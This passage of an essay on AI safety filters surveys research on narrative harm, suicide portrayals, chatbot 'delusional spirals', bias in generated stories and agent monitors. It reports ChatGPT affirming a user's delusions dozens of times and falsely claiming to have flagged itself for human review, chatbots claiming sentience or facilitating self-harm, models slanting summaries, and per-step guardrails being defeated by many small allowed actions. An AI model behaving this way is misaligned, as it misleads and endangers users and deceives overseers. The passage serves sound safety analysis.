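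Leng and colleagues came closest to counting such harms when they searched for source material. They collected 4,151 posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of extremist content. Two annotators agreed that 217 of the posts told a story whose point depended on how its parts were related, and that 64 of those stories, or 1.5% of all the posts, were hateful or otherwise harmful as a whole. The share with harmless parts could be much smaller, because the annotators didn't require each part to be harmless. The researchers made the parts harmless later, when they adapted the stories.

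Misleading messages without any invented facts are easier to find. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) analysed 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Among those whose way of misleading was identified, only 16% relied mainly on fabricated or altered content. The largest group, 24.8%, encouraged a conclusion that the evidence didn't support, and 17.6% omitted information or presented it selectively. Fact-checkers choose messages that look suspicious and have attracted attention, so these figures don't describe public messages in general. An unsupported conclusion can fit in one sentence, where a sentence-by-sentence check might catch it.

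Even a judge that reads a whole post can miss harm caused by what the post omits. One post in Yi's study gave accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden years but left out the effect of temporary pandemic relief, which was the evidence against its message. When five models received only the claims and a short description of their context, their statements of what a reader would conclude fully matched the reference answer in 84% to 97% of cases. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled, with the best model reaching a macro F1 of 52%.

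Models can also slant a summary without being told to mislead. In *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), twelve models and model settings summarised the facts behind 160 invented decisions, with three facts in favour of each choice and three against. In one version, the models were asked for a neutral summary. In the other, they worked for an institution with an ordinary goal, such as increasing enrolment, and had no instruction to mislead. The goal rarely led them to drop unfavourable facts, but they tended to mention favourable facts earlier and describe the evidence in more flattering terms. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-5.4 put the favourable fact ahead of the unfavourable one in about six more of every hundred pairs, and DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode did so in about seventeen more.

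A sentence checker might catch some of the flattering language, such as a summary calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", but no single sentence would show the change in order. Giannouris and colleagues measured only the summaries, so it is unclear whether anyone would decide differently after reading one.

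## Does the ending change what a story does to people?

If a story's ending doesn't change how people respond to it, harm carried by the whole narrative matters to critics but not to the designers of safety filters. The ideal test would randomly assign people to one of two endings of the same story and measure what they do afterwards. The psychologist Albert Bandura ran an experiment close to this with nursery-school children in 1965. Later research on suicide in films and television concerns a far more serious harm, but its comparisons are less exact.

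### The same attack with three endings

Bandura showed 66 children at Stanford University's nursery school a short film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. The film had three endings, and 22 children saw each. Psychology of Learning's open textbook chapter *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes two of them. In one, a second adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave them sweets and soft drinks. In the other, the second adult called the attacker a "big bully" and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine. In the third ending, the attack had no consequences.

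Each child then spent ten minutes alone with the doll and some other toys. Children who had seen the attacker punished copied much less of the attack than the others did, especially if they were girls. Children who had seen no consequences copied about as much as those who had seen the attacker praised. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, explain that when no punishment follows, a child takes the aggression to be acceptable. A filter that looked only for an approving last line would therefore miss an ending that encourages imitation by showing no consequences.

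In the second part of the experiment, the children were offered stickers and juice for showing what the adult in the film had done, and the difference between the groups disappeared. According to *Albert Bandura*, a summary from the University of Texas at El Paso, all three groups had learned the acts equally well, and the punishment had only discouraged children from performing them.

This result fits the earlier example of the nerve-agent recipe, which works just as well in a novel that condemns the chemist. But an ending can change whether people want to use what they have learned.

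The experiment has a weakness. The children saw an adult punished for hitting a doll, and minutes later adults left them with the same doll. They may simply have worked out what would get them into trouble in that building. Psychology of Learning gives much the same explanation, that children expected similar consequences for similar behaviour. But the tablets story would also work through such an expectation, since a patient who reads that Martin stopped his tablets and recovered may expect to recover as well.

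Other objections concern the setting. The doll is made to be hit, and in a later repetition of the procedure, children who had never come across one imitated the adult up to five times as much as children who had. Galanaki and Malafantis suggest that the strange laboratory made children anxious and led them to identify with the aggressor, although they acknowledge that no data support this. Both objections cast doubt on how much children would imitate elsewhere, but they don't explain why the ending made a difference, since all three groups had the same doll and laboratory.

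The National Television Violence Study, a survey of American programmes in the mid-1990s, used findings like Bandura's to rate risk. Its coders treated violence as riskier when a story rewarded it, justified it or left it unpunished. They recorded some features for each violent exchange and others for the scene or the whole programme, because a villain who escapes in one scene may be caught in the last. The study analysed programmes, not viewers, so it adds no new evidence that endings change how a story affects people.

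Outside the laboratory, the effects of violent media appear to be modest. Psychology of Learning cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Kim that found smaller effects than earlier ones had, and suggested that the earlier estimates may have been too high because studies with positive results are easier to publish. If violent media has only a small effect overall, the part that depends on the ending is probably small too.

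### The Werther and Papageno effects

Researchers who study suicide in the media have names for a harmful effect and a helpful one. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after media stories about a suicide. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, traces the term to the sociologist David Phillips, who in 1974 found such a rise after stories in the *New York Times*. Werther is the hero of a novel by Goethe that people blamed for a series of deaths in the 18th century. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thinking or behaviour after stories about people who get through a crisis. Its name comes from a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who changes his mind after talking to three boys. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention lists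 crisis services in other countries.)

The evidence does not clearly show that a story's ending decides its effect, although the two terms suggest this by describing stories that share a subject and differ only in outcome. Domaradzki counted 69 studies that found harm, 16 that found no effect, nine with mixed results and four that found protection. The four protective results followed newspaper strikes or new guidelines for reporters, so they show the benefit of fewer or more careful stories, not of stories about recovery. Most of the studies were also about real deaths, and only 20 were about fiction.

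*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found twelve usable studies, six of which counted deaths. Four of those six had serious methodological flaws, such as ignoring long-term trends. The other two both concerned the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. Their combined results showed 18% more suicides among young people than expected, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 27%. The two better studies of suicide attempts showed a combined rise of 33%, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise.

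The 18% figure comes from national death counts, which can't show whether the people who died had watched the series. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. An earlier meta-analysis concluded that fictional suicides have no such effect, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it pooled laboratory experiments with population studies and left out several important ones.

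If the first season did cause deaths, the death counts can't show whether a particular scene or the overall plot was responsible. Suicide-prevention organisations objected to an explicit scene, to the portrayal of seeking help as futile, and to the suggestion that a suicide might benefit other people. A local classifier could flag the scene, but the other two objections concern what the plot implies over thirteen episodes. Netflix later removed the scene, which is the change one would expect from judging the series in pieces.

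A story can affect people even when it doesn't end in death. In 1996 the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed a near-fatal suicide attempt. Domaradzki reports that hospital cases of the same kind of self-harm rose by 17% in the following week.

### Three films about a suicidal crisis

In a 2012 laboratory experiment, researchers in Vienna randomly assigned 95 people to watch one of three Hollywood films about someone who plans to end their life, each with a different ending. In *'Night, Mother*, the main character dies by suicide after her mother spends most of the film trying to dissuade her. In *A Single Man*, a grieving professor falls in love and gives up his plan, but soon dies of a heart attack. In *Elizabethtown*, a disgraced shoe designer also falls in love, and the film ends happily.

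Before and after the film, viewers filled in questionnaires, including one about their reasons for living. The researchers scored it so that higher numbers meant more suicidal thinking. For ethical reasons, they excluded anyone who scored 106 or more at the start.

Across all viewers, the change in this score didn't differ significantly between the films ($p = 0.61$). The researchers then split the viewers at the median starting score. The table shows the average scores before and after each film, and the number of viewers implied by the published averages.

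| Film | Lower starting scores | Higher starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Elizabethtown* (recovery) | 49.4 to 52.4 (15 viewers) | 96.7 to 95.5 (18 viewers) |
| *A Single Man* (recovery, then natural death) | 49.0 to 51.7 (14 viewers) | 96.7 to 101.0 (17 viewers) |
| *'Night, Mother* (suicide) | 57.3 to 56.4 (20 viewers) | 97.2 to 103.9 (11 viewers) |

Only the rise from 97.2 to 103.9 was statistically significant. It brought the average close to the cut-off the researchers had used to exclude people. This result best supports the idea that a bad ending harms vulnerable people, but it comes from about eleven viewers. The researchers made 36 such comparisons (six questionnaires, three films and two groups of viewers), so one or two significant results would be likely by chance alone. The rise after *A Single Man* was about two-thirds as large but not significant, and that difference in significance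 doesn't establish that the films had different effects.

The results for mood and life satisfaction are firmer, because the films' effects on these measures differed significantly across all viewers. Mood fell sharply after both films in which the main character dies, *'Night, Mother* and *A Single Man*. The drop was almost as large for *A Single Man*, although its main character had decided to live. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 5 to 35, rose from 27.5 to 29.0 after the film with the happy ending and stayed about the same after the other two. A sad ending therefore isn't necessarily a dangerous one, and a classifier that rated endings by how gloomy they sound would score *'Night, Mother* and *A Single Man* about the same.

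Even these firmer results can't be attributed to the endings alone, because the films differ in other ways. *Elizabethtown* is partly a romantic comedy, while *'Night, Mother* is a long argument that fails. They also have different actors, music and camera work. The researchers called for films that are identical except for the outcome of the crisis, which would be the filmed equivalent of the tablets story.

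### Cutting passages out of a film

An experiment on censorship bears more directly on filters that remove single passages. Till and Niederkrotenthaler, in *Suicide in Films*, had 154 Austrians who were not suicidal each watch a film about suicide, a censored version of it, or a drama without a suicide. Viewers' mood got worse and they became more tense and depressed, but their self-esteem and life satisfaction rose and their suicidality fell. There were no relevant differences between the groups.

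The cut and uncut films had much the same effects, but so did the drama without a suicide, so the experiment gives no sign that the uncut film did any harm of its own that a cut could have removed. It therefore doesn't support the view that harm lies in the whole story. The viewers also seem to have been in little danger to begin with. To learn whether cutting a scene protects anyone, researchers would need a film and an audience that the uncut version measurably harms, and few ethics committees would allow that.

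### Viewers who stopped partway

The second season of *13 Reasons Why*, released in May 2018, ends more hopefully than the first. In the last episode, the dead girl's mother tells Clay, a friend who has been having suicidal thoughts, that staying alive is always better, and Clay talks a classmate out of a shooting. For *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2 of 13 Reasons*, Arendt, Scherr and colleagues surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 shortly before the release and again about a month after it. By then, 214 had watched the entire season, 225 part of it and 290 none.

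Of the three groups, those who stopped partway had the worst outcomes. They scored about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale of suicide risk than the average of the other two groups, after adjustment for their earlier answers and other characteristics. They were also less optimistic and less inclined to help a suicidal acquaintance.

Arendt and colleagues paid special attention to viewers who were currently students, because students had a higher suicide risk and had been more likely to abandon the first season. Students who finished the second season reported less self-harm and less suicidal thinking than students who hadn't watched it at all. When the researchers compared closely matched viewers and non-viewers, the difference in self-harm remained, but the difference in suicidal thinking was no longer significant.

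These results don't show that the people who stopped were worse off because they saw the crisis and missed the recovery. They chose to stop, and Arendt and colleagues had predicted that distress would make people do so. The statistical adjustment accounts for how people felt before the release but not for what happened to them in the following month. Someone whose life got worse during that month might both stop watching a grim series and report more suicidal thoughts. Most of those who stopped had also seen only four of the thirteen episodes, so they missed far more than the ending.

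If stopping a story early does cause harm, a streaming guard that cuts off a chatbot's story at its darkest point could cause the same harm. The reader would get the crisis without the recovery, like a viewer who stopped after episode four. Arendt and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that distressed viewers protected themselves from something worse by stopping. Distinguishing the two would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to stop early.

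The survey also asked about a simple kind of frame, a warning Netflix placed before the first episode in which the actors said the series might not suit everyone. Among people who were interested in the season and knew it was out, 94% of those who had seen the warning watched at least some of it, compared with 74% of those who hadn't. Arendt and colleagues suspect that the warning served as advertising. Another possible explanation is that most people who saw the warning did so because they had already started the first episode.

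### Trials of recovery stories

Randomised trials avoid self-selection. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues gave 172 patients, nearly all in hospital, one of two newspaper articles. In one, someone who had been preparing for a suicide attempt described calling a crisis line instead and working through the crisis with a counsellor. The other was about a local environmental campaign. Both included a short notice about the crisis line.

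The effect depended on the diagnosis. Among the 99 patients with mood disorders, such as depression, those who read the recovery story had slightly less suicidal thinking a week later than those who read the other article, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, the story appeared to increase suicidal thinking by about 0.19 standard deviations immediately after reading. The trial's summary gives a confidence interval that excludes zero, but its discussion describes the increase as just short of significant, so it is best treated as a warning sign. Across both groups, the recovery story made patients more willing to call a crisis line and lowered their mood, but neither effect lasted the week.

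Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) ran a similar trial with 299 people aged 14 to 19, reported in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*. Half watched a five-minute video in which a 17-year-old boy explained how he had come through a suicidal crisis with help from a teacher, friends and professionals. The others watched the same boy talk about food and fitness. Immediately afterwards, suicidal thinking was 0.09 points lower in the first group, on a scale from 1 to 6. Four weeks later the difference was still 0.09 points, but the estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the benefit had faded. The recovery video also made favourable attitudes towards suicide less common, and that change lasted the four weeks.

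These trials show that a text describing a suicidal crisis can do some good. Both stories contain passages that a local classifier would probably flag, and blocking the stories would have removed a small benefit for most of the people tested. But neither trial isolates the effect of the ending. Each compared a story about recovery with something on a different subject. For good ethical reasons, nobody read the same story with a worse outcome.

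### If the reader matters more than the text

Another interpretation of this research is that the danger depends mainly on who is reading or watching. On this view, most people can watch almost anything without harm, a few are at risk from many things, and a filter that analyzes the text more closely, whether in pieces or as a whole, misses the main source of risk. Domaradzki describes two theories that fit this view. According to social learning theory, vulnerable people may learn from the media that suicide is a way to solve problems. Identification theory holds that people are drawn to imitate characters who resemble them, for instance in age, sex or emotional state.

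Much of the evidence suggests that a story's effect depends on who reads or watches it. In the three-film experiment, suicidal thinking rose significantly only among viewers who already had more of it, and most of all among those who also identified strongly with the woman in *'Night, Mother*. In the censorship experiment, the cuts made no relevant difference, but viewers who identified more with the main character had worse reactions. The patients in the hospital trial all read about the same kind of recovery, but reading about it seems to have helped one group and harmed another.

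Yet vulnerability can't explain everything. Bandura assigned the endings at random, so differences between the children can't account for why those who saw the punishment imitated less. And in the three-film experiment, whether the more vulnerable viewers got worse depended on the film. Their average score rose by nearly seven points after the suicide and fell by about one after the happy ending.

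Identification made *'Night, Mother* more harmful, but in the trial by Braun and colleagues it was part of the reason the recovery video helped. Perhaps identification determines how strongly a story affects someone, and its ending determines whether the effect is good or bad. That would explain why the three films didn't differ significantly in their effects on suicidal thinking across all viewers, since a strong effect on a few people disappears in the average. It doesn't explain why a recovery story might make some psychiatric patients worse. Those patients had a wide range of diagnoses, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear pattern among them.

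If this is roughly right, every filter that checks only the text has a problem, because it has to give the same result for every reader. This is true even of a filter that analyzes the complete work without error. A service that keeps a record of earlier conversations, as OpenAI does for signs of suicide risk, can at least take the person into account, though such records reduce privacy.

A service that knows nothing about its readers could judge each story by its effect on the most vulnerable of them. If $h(T, r)$ is the harm that text $T$ does to reader $r$, the service would block the text whenever $\max_r h(T, r)$ is too high. This applies the worst-piece rule to readers instead of sentences. If the increase in the hospital trial was real, the rule would block the recovery article for everyone, including the patients with mood disorders, whom it helped.

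## Harm that builds up over long conversations and many stories

Unlike a film, a chatbot can talk to the same person for weeks and fit each reply to what they have just written. A safety system can miss the harm that builds up in such a conversation in two ways. Each message may look no worse than an ordinary one, so the system detects nothing. Or many messages may show warning signs, but nothing counts them or nobody acts on the count. A better classifier, or one that reads more of the conversation at once, might fix the first problem. A better classifier wouldn't fix the second, which requires a counter, a threshold and someone to respond.

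### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript, which runs to more than a million words. Adler found that ChatGPT had also led Brooks to believe the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to report security holes to the National Security Agency.

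Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT began with thought experiments. As he raised doubts, ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who discuss the case for a psychiatry podcast. When he asked whether it was just hyping him up, it denied this and praised the scope, coherence and originality of his work. A tutor might write the same to a student about a good essay, but this reply was dangerous because it was one of many like it and because of what Brooks already believed.

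Dohnány and colleagues describe this process as a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's cognitive biases reinforce each other. Their simulations show that such a loop is possible, but don't establish that it caused any particular case. If they are right, the earlier sum for fifty independent stories doesn't apply to a conversation like this one. Each reassurance changes what the user writes next, so the fortieth reassurance may do far more harm than the first, even if the wording is identical.

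### Flags that nobody counted

Two months before Brooks's crisis, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released classifiers for studying emotional well-being in chats. Adler later ran some of them on parts of the transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) gives the results for a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. The warning signs were therefore easy to detect in single messages.

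A single flag of this kind means little, however, because agreeing with someone is usually harmless. If the classifier flagged half of all replies in ordinary chats (an invented figure), the worst-piece rule would flag almost every chat. Counting the flags would work much better. Over 200 replies, an ordinary chat would collect about 100 flags, give or take 7 if the flags were independent, while a chat like Brooks's would collect at least 170. Real flags cluster, so ordinary chats would vary more than that, but a gap of 70 allows for much more variation. How well a count works depends on how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats, which Zeff doesn't report.

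It is also unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). If OpenAI wasn't running them, the failure came before the missing counter, because there were no classifier results to add up.

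Brooks's attempts to report the episode are stronger evidence of a failure to respond. After breaking free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review, but it could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He objected and got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. A third, more detailed attempt was no more successful. OpenAI therefore had an accurate summary of the entire episode from the person it had harmed and still didn't act on it, so even perfect detection would have achieved little if the alerts had gone to the same support team.

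OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless on its own but be part of a more worrying pattern within or across conversations. Once its automated systems flag a conversation or account, trained reviewers look at the surrounding messages and at behaviour over time. A few weeks later, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, but these cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so Brooks's belief in his mathematics would not obviously have qualified.

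### Nineteen harmed users

One transcript can't show whether the warning signs are usually this visible. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the average is about 82, so some must be much longer.

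The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. A language model checked every message for them, with only the three preceding messages as context. Even so, it classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user too readily. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

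The logs also contain patterns that appear only across several messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who become romantic.

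These results suggest that failing to add up signs of harm across messages is the bigger problem, but they don't prove it. Moore and colleagues aimed to describe the conversations, not to detect harmful ones, so they never labelled whole conversations. Their data therefore can't show how many harmful conversations a message-by-message count would miss. It also can't show the count's false-positive rate, because they had no logs from unharmed users.

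Counting also carries over some of the classifier's mistakes. The language model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on a test sample. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of messages, but systematic ones don't. Moore and colleagues had to revise their instructions repeatedly to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere belief. A monitor that often confused the two would classify a novelist's three-month collaboration with a chatbot as a severe delusion.

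Some of the harm appeared in single replies, where an ordinary check could have caught it. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

### Signs that detectors also fail to see

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users send messages that indicate psychosis or mania. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* points out that this is at least ten times lower than the rate of these conditions in the general population. People with psychosis may use ChatGPT less or not mention their beliefs to it. The detector may also be missing many of them, in which case adding up the signs it detects would miss them too.

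According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that in long conversations a chatbot can find it hard to recognise that it has drifted into absurdity. A monitor that reads the same conversation might have the same difficulty, which would be a reason to use a separate judge that starts fresh with a short record of the facts.

Several newer tests use conversations instead of single prompts. *DelusionEval* tests how a chatbot responds to 589 partial histories, averaging about 21 messages each, from the real conversations of 18 people who reported harm. Larger and more recent models show some delusion-linked behaviours less often, but the rates remain high, and neither newer models nor more reasoning consistently improves results across all categories. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) uses 56 conversations of 20 turns to measure whether chatbots encourage,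 resist or escalate conspiratorial and disordered thinking. An article from McGill University describes a London study of 12-turn scenarios, half of which express the delusion only implicitly.

These tests are very short compared with Brooks's three weeks, and they measure whether a chatbot joins in, not whether a monitor detects the problem. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) comes closer to testing a monitor. A language model read whole dialogues and judged five times whether the user was forming a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. It sometimes flagged a dialogue at the user's first message, but a dialogue whose problem is clear from the first message is a poor test of detecting harm that builds up. Another language model had written all 30 dialogues, and real attachments probably take longer to show.

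### Scoring an alarm that comes late

An alarm on the last day of Brooks's three weeks would have been correct but too late to be of much use. Researchers who try to detect adults grooming children in online chats have dealt with this problem for longer. Their detectors typically classify a window of recent messages, then move the window along as the chat continues. A system can avoid raising an alarm over one odd exchange by waiting until several windows look suspicious.

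Like a 2021 paper by Vogt, Leser and Akbik, *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) scores detectors on both accuracy and delay. An alarm after the first turn has no penalty. The penalty then rises with each turn towards a maximum of 1, and the final score is

$$F_{\text{latency}} = F1 \times (1 - \text{median penalty})$$

The median covers only the grooming chats that the detector caught. Suppose one detector has an F1 of 0.90 and a median penalty of 0.20, and another has an F1 of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.05. The first scores 0.72 and the second 0.76, so the detector with the lower F1 ranks higher because it is faster. Missed chats lower the F1 and late alarms raise the penalty, so the two measures roughly separate missing the grooming entirely from accumulating evidence too slowly.

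As with streaming guards, each extra check made to catch predators early is another chance to flag an innocent person. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) warns that false alarms are likely to affect people having legitimate sexual or intimate conversations, such as sex workers. In its experiments, raising the thresholds to bring the false-positive rate down to 1% delayed the alarms and lowered every model's combined score.

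Records of grooming often come from evidence collected after a conviction, so they leave out offenders who were never caught. Moore and colleagues' logs have a similar bias, because most came from people who had realised that something was wrong, or from their families. In both fields, researchers probably have the least data on the cases that are hardest to recognise.

### Roles across half a million stories

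Harm can also accumulate across texts that go to different readers. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five language models of 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude. The prompts never mentioned race or gender. Some asked for a story with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. For the stories about school, the table shows how often the models gave each role to characters with certain names.

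| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |

Shieh and colleagues calculate a group's subordination ratio by dividing its share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones. Characters named Maria were 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star student, and characters named Juan were 184 times as likely. The figure for Juan is unstable because it depends on only twelve star students, but characters with that name were clearly more likely to be struggling than to be the star.

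In one story by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in his Spanish class and helps Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish. She improves, and he is glad to have helped. A reader might find it odd that Maria needs a tutor for her native language, but the story is kind, some children in her position do need one, and the prompt required a character who struggles.

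Shieh and colleagues also see a stereotype in the story's wording, which they say describes Maria with terms associated with a lack of intelligence, such as "slow". But the sentence is "Slowly, Maria gained confidence", which isn't a comment on her intelligence. A single story read this way is weak evidence of stereotyping, and much less convincing than the counts across many stories.

A judge that sees only one text at a time can't detect this kind of harm, even if it reads the complete story and understands it perfectly. If one model makes Maria the star half the time and another does so 3% of the time, both could still produce the story about the Spanish class, word for word, and the judge would have to give it the same verdict. The complaint is about how often a model produces each kind of story. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) makes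 a complaint that depends even more clearly on comparing texts, since a portrait can be too similar only to other portraits.

### A difference of half a word

The slant can be much too small to notice in any single story. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories and changed only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they had 62,873 stories across 35 countries and 12 kinds of narrator. They counted words from two published lists, one for agency (acting and achieving) and one for communion (warmth and caring for others).

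Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters, after adjustment for the model, country and narrator. The ratio of agency to communion words was 16.3% higher for sons. All 15 models with enough usable stories showed a difference in the same direction, though for one of them it was too small to be certain. But both kinds of word appeared in more than 98% of stories for either child, and in a story of 200 tokens the difference is about half an agency word.

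If agency words occurred at random, it would take about 180 stories for daughters and 180 for sons before the difference between them reached two standard errors. A parent who read one of each every night would have to count the words for about six months to notice it. *Biased Tales* (2025), by Rooein and colleagues, also found differences by gender and culture in the main characters of generated children's stories, and *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extended the analysis to more languages.

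None of this establishes how much harm the stories do. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words for all characters, not just the hero, and tested no children. Shieh and colleagues infer psychological harm from earlier research on stereotypes, not from people who had read their stories. Some of the models' slant may also be inherited from older stories. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) found that one in four types of event in traditional fairy tales was significantly more common for one sex, with domestic tasks such as cleaning and cooking falling mostly to female characters.

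Other faults in generated stories lie in particular passages. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India marked the places where stories misrepresented their culture, such as errors about food or social customs. A filter that checks each sentence could in principle catch such errors, but it couldn't catch the fault in Maria's case, because no sentence about her is wrong.

A developer can find the imbalance by checking a record of the model's outputs, but blocking stories is a poor way to correct it. To make Maria the star as often as the struggling student, a filter would have to block about 97% of the stories in which she struggles, even though nearly all of them might be acceptable individually. It would make more sense to change how the model assigns names and roles, then generate several thousand new stories and count again.

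## Do unsafe agent runs contain an unsafe step?

An AI agent can also do harm by repeating an action that is allowed each time. Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds under $100 without approval, and in one afternoon the agent issues thirty refunds of $90 to the same account. Each refund is within the limit, but together they total $2,700. A sample policy that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives developers allows any refund under $1,000, so it would allow thirty refunds of $900.

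The table shows how three judges would handle the $90 refunds if the shop also wanted no account to receive more than $500.

| Judge | What it checks | Verdict | Paid out by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step judge | Each refund alone | Passes all thirty | $2,700 |
| Prefix judge | The proposed refund and everything before it | Stops the sixth refund | $450 |
| Finished-run judge | The complete log | Flags the run | $2,700 |

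The finished-run judge is correct but too late to stop the refunds, although the shop can still try to get its money back. The prefix judge does best, but only because someone set a $500 limit. Without a limit, it would have to decide when repetition becomes suspicious, and even thirty refunds could be legitimate if a hotel had bought thirty faulty lamps. Reviewers could all agree that the finished run looks like fraud and still disagree about whether it went wrong at the fifth refund or the fifteenth.

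AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that developers can already use to keep a running total under a threshold, limit how often an action runs, or require approval before an action. These rules depend on the history of a single session, so thirty refunds in thirty separate sessions would probably pass.

*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit. If a call would exceed a softer threshold for normal behaviour, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. If that threshold started at $500, an agent that kept insisting would be held up five times in thirty refunds but still pay out the full $2,700. Such a threshold may help an agent notice its own mistake, but it won't stop one that is following a fraudster's instructions.

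The same pattern also occurs where no money is involved. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gives the example of an agent that extracts a set of records through many small database queries, each of which it has permission to make.

### Unsafe alone or unsafe in context

Whether the refund run contains an unsafe step depends on whether we judge the sixth refund alone or with the previous five. It is identical to the first and breaks no rule on its own, but the six together take the account over $500.

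If each step is judged in the context of the steps before it, nearly every unsafe run must contain an unsafe step. Any run that does something irreparable has a first step at which it becomes irreparable, and that step is unsafe given what came before. It is more useful to ask how often a run is unsafe even though every step would pass if judged alone.

Under many business rules, an agent run can be unsafe even when each step looks safe by itself. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), permission for an action can depend on earlier actions, existing records, prior authorisation, what the user has been shown, and whether the agent has already tried the same thing.

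*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 risky runs, each paired with a harmless run that ends in the same action. For example, a marketing agent might launch the same campaign in both runs but have the required approval in only one. A checker that received only the final action detected 9% of the violations. An auditor that first worked out the state of the workflow, such as which approvals existed and what data a document contained, detected 96% and passed 94% of the harmless runs.

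Part of this gap is by design, because Cong and colleagues accepted a risky run only if no single action revealed the violation. The auditor also had access to approval records and data-sensitivity labels, so its advantage didn't come only from reading earlier steps.

Reading the earlier steps was not enough. A rule-based guard that checked the full prefix but didn't work out the state failed to prevent 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, which reasons about the run, still failed to prevent 39%. A prefix judge that has all the evidence can therefore still miss the crucial fact, such as that an approval was never given.

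A four-week audit of a real company's marketing agent gives some evidence on whether this happens in practice. The auditor's detection rate was 49 percentage points higher than that of a checker limited to the final action. In one workflow, the agent was about to take the routine step of sending a draft to an outside marketing platform, but the draft contained internal pricing information. Ordinary outcome checks found violations in only 8% of workflows, partly because they ignored harm that had not yet happened. The extra check typically took 0.43 seconds and cost about a quarter of a cent per action.

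### How benchmarks define an unsafe run

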